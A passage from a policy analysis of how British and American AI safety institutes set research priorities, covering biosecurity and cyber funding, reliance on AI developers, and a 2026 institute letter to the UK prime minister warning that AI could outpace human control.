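Incidents also influenced British spending. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the October funding with security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models. But those incidents involved computers, so they don't explain why biosecurity received the most on the Treasury's list. An older worry about engineered diseases and the wish to build up British science probably mattered too.

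National-security framing fits the biosecurity money better, and it also fits the institute's new work with the Home Office and the absence of power centralisation from both institutes' agendas. TechTarget argues that security threats get attention first because they are easier to identify and governments already have departments to deal with them. It is obvious who in government should respond to a foreign cyberattack, whereas the concentration of wealth might be the responsibility of the finance ministry, the competition authority or nobody. National-security framing can protect research on loss of control if scientists persuade ministers that an uncontrollable model is a security threat, as seems to have happened in Britain.

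Both governments do so much cyber testing partly because the results are easy to measure. A model either breaks into a practice network or it doesn't, and the British institute has built more than 80 automated cyber tests. Loss of control is much harder to measure, but the institute studies it by dividing it into skills that a test can score. The difficulty of measuring a risk therefore depends partly on how much money and time a government has already spent on it. An instruction to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks can keep a neglected risk hard to demonstrate, because less work goes into developing tests for it. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) describes how frontier AI exposes the limits of current tests, which suggests that even well-funded testing may be falling behind.

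Both institutes depend on developers to show them models voluntarily, which gives their scientists a reason to be cautious. The British institute also describes itself as a technical partner to AI developers. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Britain's new biosecurity laboratory will depend on companies even more. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered it up to £200 million in credits for their models, compared with £100 million of public money. Scientists there may be reluctant to study whether the country should do without those models. This is a guess based on their incentives, and nobody has shown that either institute avoided a subject to please a company.

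A change of government best explains what the institutes dropped. Fortune (2025) reported the British change of name alongside the new American administration's demand for a less cautious approach to AI. Bias and misinformation were politically contentious in Washington, and the Action Plan recommended deleting references to misinformation and diversity from an official risk guide. Belief in AI's inevitability gives no reason to stop studying bias, since a government that expects every employer to use AI should be more interested in whether AI treats applicants fairly.

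All of these explanations are compatible with the inevitability assumption, and it could be part of several of them. A government that thinks AI is coming regardless will naturally ask its security services to prepare and value good relations with the companies that build AI. But a government with no view about inevitability might do the same things for the reasons above.

### Defence and adaptation

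Catastrophic-risk research in Britain has expanded since the government began using more insistent language about growth and the pace of AI. The US evidence is more mixed. Loss of control disappeared from the centre's mandate, then returned in the Action Plan, presented as research that would make AI more useful. Testing for cyber and biological dangers continued throughout. This record is hard to reconcile with the idea that the inevitability assumption suppresses catastrophic-risk research as a whole.

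There is a better case that the assumption of inevitability steers the research. Public scientists study how attackers might use AI, how to strengthen safeguards and how society can cope as AI spreads. They visibly do much less work on how to slow the race, verify a halt or do without a system, which would seem pointless to someone who thought AI's course was settled. But Donelan's founding paper had much the same omissions, even though she insisted in it that people could direct AI, so the assumption is probably one cause among several. The institute's narrow role is another. Governments tend to ask technical bodies about technical dangers and reserve the decision to stop for ministers, who may then have nobody working on it.

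Events in London in late November 2026 show this division. On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute believed, with great uncertainty, that "on the current course" AI's abilities could grow faster than people's capacity to control them. It also said that AI capable of improving itself without human involvement had come much closer in recent months, and that there was no reliable evidence that existing safety techniques would be adequate for much more powerful systems.

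Burnham made the letter public the next day without playing it down. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that he called for international agreement on four guardrails, which are that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should check their work, and AI should serve the public good. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI and promised to put the subject at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

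The four guardrails did not include a pause, although stepping in might sometimes mean stopping a system, and independent checks would help verify a halt. Burnham did not say what test result would show that AI had crossed his line, or what governments would do if it had. The institute could define both in the proposed international standards it is due to publish before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Its warning was about the current course, and ministers could also ask it to compare that course with a slower one.
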